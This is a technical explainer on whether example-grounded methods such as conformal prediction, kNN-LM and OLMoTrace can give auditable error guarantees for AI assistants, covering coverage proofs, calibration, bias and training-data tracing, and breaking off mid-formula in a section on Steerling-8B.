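# Can example-grounded prediction give auditable guarantees for general-purpose assistants?

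## What a guarantee is and what makes it auditable

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers arbitrary requests in free text, often with the help of search and other tools. Example-grounded prediction covers methods that tie the assistant's output to specific examples a person can inspect: text from the model's training data, passages fetched while it answers, or past questions with known correct answers. These methods developed separately in machine learning and statistics. Some help a reader see where an answer came from, while others quantify how often answers are wrong.

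A guarantee is a stated bound on how often a defined error occurs, under named assumptions. It is auditable if someone other than the developer can obtain the evidence needed to check it. A company's statement that its assistant is "highly reliable" is not a guarantee, because it gives no bound on errors. A theorem about data that only the company can see may be a guarantee without being auditable.

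In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will see many claims about error rates and will have to work out which ones an outsider can test.

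### How an assistant produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats, building an answer one token at a time. Developers train the network on the same task, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Further training on good answers and on ratings then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

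The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Passages that lead to similar predictions tend to have hidden states close together, so the distance between two hidden states can measure how similarly the model treats two passages. Several example-grounded methods use that distance to find the stored examples nearest to a new input.

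A language model's weights don't record which training documents contributed to which answer, because training mixes the effects of all of them. A token's probability measures how likely it is as a continuation, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. Language models often assign high probability to wrong answers, which *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) cites as motivation for its work on error rates.

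### Two things an overseer may want to know

Suppose an assistant tells a pharmacist that a patient can safely take two drugs together. An overseer may want to know which examples the answer is based on, such as a clinical trial or a forum post. Or the overseer may want to know how often the assistant gets drug-interaction questions wrong.

Knowing where an answer came from is different from knowing how often the assistant is wrong. The assistant can draw on an accurate trial report and still misstate its result. If it has an error rate of 2% over ten thousand drug questions, a pharmacist cannot tell from that rate where a particular answer came from or whether it is one of the wrong ones. The two also require different evidence. Tracing an answer requires access to the training text or the documents the system fetched, while estimating an error rate requires questions like the ones people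 really ask, with trustworthy correct answers. Because a guarantee bounds a frequency, tracing alone cannot provide one, though it is useful for finding out why an error happened.

Five questions help to pin down any claimed guarantee:

1. Which error does it bound? A false statement, a correct answer missing from a list and a citation that fails to support its sentence are all errors, and a low rate of one is compatible with a high rate of another.
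2. Over which cases does it hold? It may cover all requests on average, or each topic and each group of users separately.
3. Under which assumptions? Usually these concern how the cases used to establish the bound relate to the cases met in use.
4. Who can check it, and with what evidence?
5. What does it cost in usefulness? An assistant that refuses every request never makes a false statement.

### Split conformal prediction on a multiple-choice question

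Most of these questions have unusually clear answers for conformal prediction, which makes it a good standard of comparison for the other methods. It uses past labeled cases, the calibration set, to set a threshold with a provable error rate on new cases of the same kind. It returns a prediction set, which is a set of candidate answers built to contain a correct one with a stated probability. In the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, the developer fits the model on one part of the data and sets the threshold on another.

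The procedure is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, applied it to LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on exam questions with four options. One of their biology questions is about a piece of potato dropped into pure water, and the right answer is B, that water moves into the potato. The researchers gave the model each question with its options, took its next-token scores for only the letters A, B, C and D, and used softmax to turn those scores into probabilities.

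The procedure then runs as follows, here with 99 calibration questions and a tolerated error rate, written α, of 0.1.

1. Score each calibration question by taking one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the model gave it 0.97, the score is 0.03. If the model gave it 0.20, the score is 0.80, so a high score marks a bad miss.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 99 the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Call the 90th smallest score q.
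3. For a new question, score every option as if it were the right one, and keep each option that scores at or below q.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.85. An option then stays in the prediction set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four potato options 0.30, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.05, their scores are 0.70, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.95, and the prediction set is {A, B}. If the model gives one option 0.96, the set contains only that option. If it gives all four options equal probability, each scores 0.75 and all four stay in the set.

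The method guarantees that the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%. This probability is called the method's coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the guarantee holds for any model and any scoring rule, however poor.

### Why the threshold works

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. Cases drawn independently from one source satisfy this. So do cases drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool, such as a bank of exam questions, even though those draws are not independent.

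Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores and let sₙ₊₁ be the score of the right option on the new question. The score sₙ₊₁ exists when the question arrives, but nobody can compute it until they know the right answer. The right option is in the prediction set exactly when sₙ₊₁ is at most q.

We assume for simplicity that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. Since the same fixed rule produced each score from exchangeable cases, the scores are exchangeable too, so the new one is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. It falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Setting k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ makes this probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration questions and k = 90, it is 90/100, or exactly 90%.

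The n + 1 in the formula counts the new case along with the n calibration questions, which matters when data are scarce. With eight calibration questions and α = 0.1, the required rank is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to keep every option. By the same arithmetic, with 99 calibration questions the method can guarantee an error rate below 1% only by always keeping every option.

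When no scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% for n = 99 at the same α. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) notes that ties can push coverage above this limit, though never below the guaranteed minimum. Ties are common when a company does not expose its model's probabilities. Outside researchers then often ask the model the same question many times and score each option by how often it comes up, and a count out of ten or twenty takes few distinct values. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are somewhat larger than necessary.

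The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, which makes the method attractive for auditing a system whose weights are secret. It depends entirely on the calibration cases and new cases being exchangeable. A developer breaks this assumption by tuning the scoring rule on the calibration questions, or by dropping awkward ones after seeing their scores. A change in the type of question breaks it too. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on high-school computer science and tested it on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%. The procedure also needs a list of options to score, which free text doesn't provide. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* that a finite sample of a model's answers may not contain a right one.

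### What the 90% averages over

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the 90% figure is an average over both possible calibration sets and possible questions. Either average can hide something an overseer would care about.

A developer who drew another 99 calibration questions would get a different threshold and therefore a different long-run coverage. If the cases are independent draws from one source and no scores tie, the distribution of this realized coverage is known exactly. For each of the n calibration scores, the share of all possible scores at or below it behaves like a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The realized coverage is the share for q, which is the k-th smallest of these n numbers, so it follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. For 99 questions and α = 0.1, the distribution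 is Beta(90, 10).

Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is close to α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for n = 100 and just under 1 point for n = 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage with 1,000 cases is typically between 88% and 92%, and recommend calibration sets of about that size. With 99 cases, coverage follows Beta(90, 10), so about 6% of calibration sets give true coverage below 85%. Kumar and colleagues had as few as 50 calibration questions in some subjects, where the standard deviation is about 4 points. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, their coverage met the 90% target in all sixteen subjects.

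A deployed assistant uses one threshold computed from one calibration set, so its coverage depends on which cases that set happened to contain. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a stricter threshold whose own error rate stays below α with a stated confidence. For 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and 90% confidence, the threshold is the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st, which is only slightly stricter. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws from one source, because exchangeability alone is not enough.

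The problem of averaging over questions is harder to fix. Marginal coverage is the success rate averaged over all cases, while conditional coverage is the success rate within a given group or for a given kind of input. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, marginal coverage is 90% and a 90% guarantee still holds. Milder gaps are easier to miss. Coverage of 60% in group B and a little over 93% in group A also averages 90%.

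The same thing happens with language models when prompts vary in difficulty. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) found that a single threshold for all prompts gave coverage below target on hard prompts and above it on easy ones, in synthetic data where they controlled the difficulty. Without further assumptions, a developer cannot guarantee exact conditional coverage for every possible input, but can often guarantee it for a few groups named in advance.

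### Checking coverage from outside

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simple test of whether a developer has implemented the method correctly. The tester pools the labeled cases, splits them at random into a calibration part and a validation part, computes the threshold on the first and the coverage on the second, and repeats this many times. The average coverage should be close to 1 − α. The test takes little compute because the tester can compute each case's score once and reuse it in every split.

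The test's weakness for an auditor is that random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable by construction. The test will catch a programming mistake, but it will also pass a system whose calibration questions look nothing like users' requests. To test the exchangeability assumption itself, an auditor needs fresh cases from actual use, with correct answers supplied by someone independent of the developer.

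Sample size also affects how much an audit can show. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much observed coverage should vary when the calibration and test samples are both finite. With 100 calibration cases and 100 fresh ones, the standard deviation is about 4.2 points, so observing 84% coverage against a 90% target is weak evidence of a problem. With 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and the same result would be strong evidence.

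To audit the guarantee, an outsider needs the scoring rule as frozen before calibration, the calibration cases with their answers, the threshold, and a sample of real requests with the model's scores on them. An auditor under contract might obtain all of this. A journalist or an academic would usually have to work without the real requests and, for a commercial assistant, often without the model's probabilities too.

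Coverage alone is also a poor measure of quality. If the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of options, just large enough to hit the coverage target. On four-option questions with a 90% target, they would keep about 3.6 options on average, which satisfies the theorem but is useless. An audit should report the size of the sets along with their coverage. Small sets are useful. Kumar and colleagues found that the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small, so an operator can use set size to choose which questions to send to a human. Vishwakarma and colleagues asked the model each question again with only the options in the set, and accuracy generally went up.

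### Bias and out-of-distribution error

Two kinds of failure worry overseers of general-purpose assistants in particular, and a good average conceals both of them.

In judging guarantees, bias means a systematic difference between groups of people in how often they experience a defined error. An assistant is biased in this sense if it wrongly answers 5% of medical questions from native English speakers and 15% of comparable questions from others. This definition is narrower than the everyday one and misses some kinds of unfairness. If the people who labeled the calibration cases shared a prejudice, the "correct" answers reflect it, and equal error rates measured against those answers are weak evidence of fairness. Groups can also have equal coverage but get unequal service, as when one typically gets a single answer and another gets a set of four.

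An out-of-distribution error is a mistake on an input unlike those used for training or calibration, such as a question about a drug approved last week or a request in a dialect that the calibration set lacks. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, it is hard to establish that an input is unlike the training data. It is easier to check whether the input is unlike the calibration set, because an auditor can read a thousand cases.

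Bias can occur even when exchangeability holds, because marginal coverage allows errors to concentrate in one group. Out-of-distribution inputs violate exchangeability, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

One natural way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to add a detector that makes the system abstain when an input looks strange. Angelopoulos and Bates work through a design that uses calibration data to set two limits. The detector wrongly flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs, and among those it lets through, the prediction set misses the right answer at most 10% of the time. Because the calibration set contains only ordinary inputs, neither limit bounds the share of strange inputs that the detector misses.

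## Nearest-neighbor language models: predicting each word from stored examples

Conformal prediction can bound an error rate, but it doesn't show which examples an answer came from. Nearest-neighbor language models make those examples visible, but generally without an error bound. For every word, a search program looks up similar passages in a store of text, and a person can read the ones that raised or lowered the word's probability. The best-known design is kNN-LM ("k-nearest-neighbor language model"). *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced it by adding this lookup to an ordinary language model, with no further training.

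### How kNN-LM predicts a word

The developer first runs the network once over a collection of text, which can be the network's training data or text it was not trained on. For each position, the developer stores the network's hidden state together with the token that came next. These pairs make up the datastore, which has one entry for every token in the collection.

Predicting the next token of a new text then takes four steps.

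1. The network computes a hidden state for the new text, along with its own next-token probabilities, p_LM.
2. The search program finds the k stored hidden states closest to the new one. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024 and measured closeness by squared Euclidean distance.
3. Each neighbor gets a weight proportional to exp(−d), where d is its distance, and the weights are scaled to add up to one. A token's neighbor probability, p_kNN, is the total weight of the neighbors that have it as their stored next token.
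4. The two probabilities are mixed: p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The Louvre is a museum in" and the search returns three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 3. The values of exp(−d) are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the stored next token is "Paris" for the first and third neighbors and "France" for the second, p_kNN for "Paris" is 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755. If the network alone gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 0.49.

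Many later versions divide the distances by a number called the temperature before taking the exponential. A temperature of 10 would change the three weights to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the nearest neighbor would have only slightly more influence than the others instead of dominating the prediction.

### What an auditor can read off

An auditor who has the network, the datastore and the settings can repeat this calculation for any word and list every neighbor with its weight. In the example, the first neighbor contributed exactly 0.166 to the final probability of "Paris" and the third contributed exactly 0.022.

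The neighbors account for less than half of the prediction, though. Of the 0.49, about 61% (0.30) came from the network's own prediction, and the datastore doesn't show which training documents lie behind that part. Adding the neighbors changes a token's probability by λ(p_kNN − p_LM), so they can raise or lower it by at most λ. If the network gives a wrong word a probability of 0.90 and no neighbor contains it, the word still has a probability of 0.675 and will usually be chosen.

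The network also determines which examples count as near, because the distances are between its own hidden states. A network computes several states for each position, and the developer has to pick one. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six from the final layer and found that the choice noticeably affected the quality of the predictions. Even a very near neighbor may not support the sentence the model is writing.

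### The original results

Researchers usually evaluate such models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a test text. A model that always split its probability evenly among 16 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 16.

Khandelwal and colleagues started with a 247-million-parameter model trained on WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, and built a datastore of 103 million entries from the same training text. Using the datastore lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Letting the model also look up earlier parts of the test document lowered it to 15.79, a record at the time.

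In a second experiment, "Generalization through Memorization" trained a model on only 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion tokens. Looking up the examples worked better than training on them, with a perplexity of 13.73 compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens (lower is better).

The lookup also helped with unfamiliar text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, and adding a datastore of books lowered it to 20.47, although a model trained on books reached 11.89. The best λ was 0.25 on WikiText-103 but 0.65 when moving to books. Relying more on the examples worked better when the text was new to the network, so an auditor could also account for more of each prediction.

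### Why the lookup helps

The first result is puzzling because the network had already trained on every passage in that datastore. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested several explanations. In one experiment, they removed the datastore and trained a second output layer in its place. This layer read the hidden state that kNN-LM uses for its search, which comes slightly earlier in the network than the one the ordinary output layer reads. Mixing the two layers' predictions lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with roughly 19.1 with the datastore. They estimated that this recovered about 55% of the datastore's gain.

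They found that the temperature and the search program's shortcuts made smaller contributions in some settings. Searching a large datastore exactly is slow, so the program checks only part of it and uses approximate distances. This approximate search gave better predictions than an exact one, possibly because it kept the model from following its training text too closely.

A neighbor list accurately records what went into the calculation, but more than half of the improvement was possible without consulting any individual example. The list is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that those examples produced the improvement.

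Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, found a case where the lookup helps a model generalize. They invented 500 villagers and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on sentences that named a villager, added an irrelevant description and then named the villager's child. The test sentences left out the description. The fine-tuned model gave the right children far too little probability, and adding nearest neighbors helped. But a small network trained to predict the next token from the stored hidden states helped even more. On ordinary Wikipedia text, this network achieved a bit under half of the datastore's gain and used less than 4% of the storage. The researchers say the reason for the benefit is still not fully clear.

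Khandelwal and colleagues suggested, from individual examples, that a datastore is most useful for rare patterns such as names and facts. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) measured this across a whole test set and found that the datastore was less useful for rare words than for common ones. The study used GPT-2 XL with a Wikipedia datastore in which "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times. Where "FreeBSD" was the correct next word, the neighbors gave it an average probability of 0.03, compared with 0.32 from the network alone. For "song", which occurred 67,141 times, the averages were 0.53 from the neighbors and 0.42 from the network.

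When the correct next word was among the rarest, it was often missing from all 1,024 neighbors, which makes its neighbor probability zero. Compressing the datastore also distorted the hidden states of rare words more than those of common ones. Nishida and colleagues didn't compare groups of people, but predictions about a community would probably suffer in the same way if its names and places seldom appeared in the stored text, and average perplexity wouldn't reveal it.

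### Free text and reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word of human-written text, but an assistant has to continue text it wrote itself. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested a small GPT-2 model whose perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with a datastore. The model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages for 150 tokens each, with and without retrieval. Neither version scored consistently better on automatic measures of quality. Retrieval also didn't make the people and places in the continuations match those in the real text any better, and a closer match would have been a sign of fewer invented facts. Three professional editors compared pairs of continuations and preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time.

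The human comparison could have missed a modest improvement, because each editor judged only 45 pairs and the editors often disagreed. Still, Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why lower perplexity didn't lead to better generated text. First, the datastore improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens and worsened the other 58%. Perplexity fell anyway because the gains were large, but in a long passage the many small losses can cancel them out. Second, the neighbors became less informative as the passage grew. The search starts from the hidden state of the text so far, and the more of that text the model has written, the less it resembles the human writing in the datastore. The neighbors' predictions spread over more words and diverged further from the network's.

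The second reason is more troubling for an overseer, because the neighbors are least reliable in long answers, where a reader most needs help finding the source of a statement.

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks with right answers. They built one datastore of 610 million tokens, mostly news and Wikipedia, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The datastores tended to help with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but they made results slightly worse on most tasks that required reasoning or combining facts. The researchers searched for the best value of λ on two of the question sets and found that it was close to zero, which means the model did best when it almost ignored the neighbors.

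Their examples show that inspecting the retrieved neighbors can reveal why a model answered wrongly. When asked to name the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model correctly answered "Tesco" without the datastore but "Asda" with it. The top neighbor was a news item in which the words "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda". In another case, a model counting musical instruments answered 10 instead of 11, and its neighbors came from passages about scheduling and passwords whose next token happened to be a number. Irrelevant neighbors can also produce correct answers. In one example, passages from mathematics textbooks led a model to classify a review correctly.

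Geng and colleagues then asked whether better retrieval would solve the problem. They built datastores that included the test questions with their answers, so that the right answer was always among the neighbors. The results improved greatly:

| Question set | Model alone | With the right answer among the neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 55.8% | 95.6% |
| Natural Questions | 23.6% | 46.4% |
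| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 25.1% | 49.9% |

About half of the answers on the last two sets were still wrong. Better retrieval would help, but even when the right answer is among the retrieved neighbors, other neighbors or the network's own prediction can outweigh it. Geng and colleagues caution that larger models or datastores might behave differently. The models of 2026 are far stronger than the ones they tested, so we can't tell from their experiments how much a datastore would help or hurt today's models.

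### Inspecting, editing and deleting examples

The best argument for kNN-LM is that it gives developers more control over the data. A developer can delete a document's entries from the datastore, whereas removing its influence from a network's weights generally requires retraining the network. Correcting a document is almost as easy as deleting it. The developer has to run the network over the corrected document again, because every hidden state after the change will differ, but doesn't have to train anything.

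In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed a system around this property. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter network only on text with low legal risk, such as out-of-copyright works and openly licensed code, and put riskier text, such as news and copyrighted books, in datastores. The network alone did poorly on kinds of text missing from its training data. Its average perplexity across eight of them was 19.0, against 11.3 for Pythia, a comparable model trained on riskier data. Adding a datastore for each kind of text lowered the average to 12.0. On hospital notes, perplexity fell from 19.0 to 6.6, well below Pythia's 13.1. These results depend on the developer already having a collection of the right kind of text.

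One experiment tested deletion with the Harry Potter novels. For each of the seven books, it measured perplexity with the other six in the datastore and again with no Harry Potter books in it. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the network with no datastore.

Min and colleagues write that text removed from the datastore is "guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions". This follows from the formula, since a deleted entry can't be a neighbor, and an outsider with access to the datastore could check it. But the guarantee covers only a document's influence and puts no limit on errors. It also holds only if the network never trained on the document and no copy or long quotation of it remains elsewhere in the datastore. The original kNN-LM experiment fails the first condition, because its datastore and training data were the same text.

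Keeping text out of the weights also has drawbacks. The system ran considerably slower than the network alone, and Min and colleagues warn that relying on old books for training may worsen racial bias and hostility toward marginalized groups. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* that a kNN-LM with a private datastore leaked more private information than a model trained on the same data. To protect specific secrets, they had to remove them from both the datastore and the training data of the network that computes the hidden states. A developer with a sensitive datastore therefore has a good reason not to open it to outside auditors.

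### Very large datastores

Storing one entry per token takes a lot of space. Xu and colleagues needed about 300 gigabytes for 150 million tokens, or 2 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take up 2,000 terabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 64 bytes, which would reduce the total to 64 terabytes plus the search index, but would introduce the distortion that Nishida and colleagues found for rare words. The system also has to search the stored entries for every token it writes.

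Datastores of more than a trillion tokens exist, but they store passages rather than individual next-word examples. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) describes MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. The MassiveDS team published the passages and the search index, so anyone can check what they contain. An earlier system, RETRO, also used a collection in the trillion-token range, but it was proprietary. Small models with access to MassiveDS could outperform larger ones without it on questions that depend on factual knowledge. These models read the retrieved passages as part of their input, so there is no formula for each passage's share of a prediction, as there is for each stored example in kNN-LM.

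Interest in kNN-LM revived in 2025 and 2026, largely as a way to train other networks. *Memory Decoder* (2025) and *MLP Memory* (2025) describe small networks that learn to imitate the neighbor probabilities, so the finished model doesn't need to search. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended this to a datastore of 207 billion tokens. Ordinary search software couldn't handle that size, so they compressed the entries and split the search across many processors. They then trained "memory" networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the results. A 410-million-parameter model paired with the largest of these averaged 37.3 on 17 benchmarks, about the same as a 12-billion-parameter model, and the pair had 39% fewer parameters in total. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) likewise replaces the search with a trained approximation.

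This makes the method practical but removes most of its advantages for auditing. The memory network's output comes without a list of neighbors, and nobody can remove a document from the network by deleting an entry. An auditor could still run the original search to see which passages the network had learned to imitate. But when Wei and colleagues compared the search with the network on 1,024 positions from the training text of a biology memory, the top choices matched only 87% of the time. In the other 13%, the auditor would be looking at neighbors that favored a different word.

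Other researchers have kept the searchable datastore. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses one to estimate which parts of a supplied text account for each word of an answer. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses kNN-LM to study how models handle the grammar of rare words.

### Whether an error bound follows

kNN-LM gives no bound on errors, because it still outputs only a next-word probability. In the Louvre example, 0.755 means that neighbors with about three quarters of the weight continued with "Paris". The probability would be the same if those stored passages were wrong.

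Researchers can attach a bound to the neighbors, but it applies only to a set of candidate next tokens. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) combines the datastore with conformal prediction. The datastore holds a score with each hidden state for how badly the model predicted the next token there. For each new token, the method finds the 100 nearest entries, gives closer ones more weight, and computes a conformal threshold from their scores, which it uses to choose the set of candidates.

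Text that a model is in the middle of writing isn't exchangeable with the stored text, so they relied on a version of the theorem that allows for differences. It guarantees that the set contains the right token with probability at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ εᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the scaled weight of stored case i, and εᵢ measures how far the distribution that produced case i is from the one that produced the new case. If the stored cases are just like the new one, the sum is zero and the usual guarantee returns. If they are very different, the bound can drop so low that it is useless. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is hard to estimate, so an auditor can't turn the formula into a number. They also note that the original proof requires weights chosen independently of the data, while theirs depend on the distances.

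In tests with a 90% target, the prediction sets for a small language model contained the right token about 94% of the time, but they averaged 17% of the vocabulary, which is thousands of tokens. For a German-to-English translation model, the sets contained the right token only about 83% of the time.

Even dependable 90% coverage for each token would guarantee little about a whole answer. The 10% chances of a miss can add up, so once answers reach ten tokens, the bound allows every answer to contain a miss. The "right" token is also only the one in a reference text, which may itself be false. When an assistant writes freely, there is no reference text, and Ulmer and colleagues point out that coverage then can't be measured. A bound on false answers would need stored examples labeled by whether each answer was correct, as in methods that use nearest neighbors to verify finished answers.

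## Matching an answer to training text: OLMoTrace, Steerling-8B and prototype models

A kNN-LM can list the stored examples behind part of a prediction because it looks them up while generating text. Ordinary assistants don't look anything up in their training data, so connecting their answers to that data requires another method. One option is to search the training text after the answer is finished. Another is to design the network so that each prediction passes through units tied to groups of training examples.

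Either way, the reader sees some training text, which can be related to the answer in three ways. Suppose an assistant writes that the Space Needle in Seattle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and a tool displays a travel page that gives the date in the same words. The page resembles the answer, as anyone can confirm by reading both. The system may also have used the page, or numbers computed from it, while producing the answer, as kNN-LM uses its neighbors. Finally, the page may have caused the answer through training, meaning that the assistant would have answered differently, or with less confidence, if the developer had left the page out of the training data.

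A training text's resemblance to an answer doesn't show that the assistant used the text or that the text caused the answer. The assistant may have learned the date from an encyclopedia, in which case the travel page made no difference. A Korean guidebook could also have caused the answer without sharing a word with it. An overseer who wants to know where an error or a bias came from needs to know its causes, but today's tracing systems mostly show text that just resembles the output.

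### Word-for-word matches in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace looks for training text with the same wording as a model's answer, which is the strictest kind of match. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, built it for its OLMo language models. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present it as the first system to search a model's complete training data, at a scale of trillions of tokens, while the user waits. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion parameters, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples used in the final stage of training to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

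The search has five steps.

1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.
2. For each stretch, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 stretches for an answer of 458 tokens.
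3. It retrieves up to ten passages containing each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The comparison is with the user's prompt and the answer together.

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 builds an index called a suffix array in advance. A suffix is all the text from a given position onward, and the array lists every position in the alphabetical order of its suffix. To find the longest match starting at a particular word of the answer, the program looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in the list. Texts that begin alike are grouped together in alphabetical order, so the longest match is at one of the two entries next to that place.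 Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list left to search, and the program runs the lookups for all positions in the answer in parallel.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors.

### What a match proves

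A match proves that the words occur in the training data, and anyone with the data can confirm it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. The paper's subtitle suggests a stronger link, since it refers to tracing outputs "back to" training tokens. The idea that training examples with the same wording are likely to have influenced the answer is what they call a heuristic.

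One of their examples shows why the caution is needed. An OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and one line of its solution appeared word for word in the training data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. This is a textbook calculation, so we can't tell from the match whether the model had memorized the line or would have written it anyway after seeing thousands of similar ones.

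Highlights don't show that an answer is well supported. The second step keeps the rarest matching stretches in proportion to the answer's length, so the program will highlight text in nearly any answer, including one that is wrong or about something the training data barely covers.

The documents often aren't closely related to the answer either. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 to 3, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. With the final settings, 63% of the top-ranked documents scored 2 or 3, which counted as relevant. That standard is lenient, since a passage about a side effect of breast cancer treatment would score 2 for a question about the symptoms of breast cancer.

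Exact matching misses sources too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which doesn't change what the program does. Each renamed variable interrupts the match. Excerpts of seven tokens often contained no renamed variable, and OLMoTrace did well on them. Longer excerpts broke into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. On excerpts of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a 100-point measure of how near the top the true source ranked. Paraphrased prose and translations would cause the same problem.

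### Steerling-8B's search by meaning

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, comes with a search that can find related text even when the wording differs. Its developer, Guide Labs, released it in February 2026 and has a commercial interest in how people judge it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) later described the design in full.

Instead of writing one token after another, Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, starts from a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. Its more unusual feature comes just before the output, where the network splits its hidden state h into three parts:

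h = k + u + ε.

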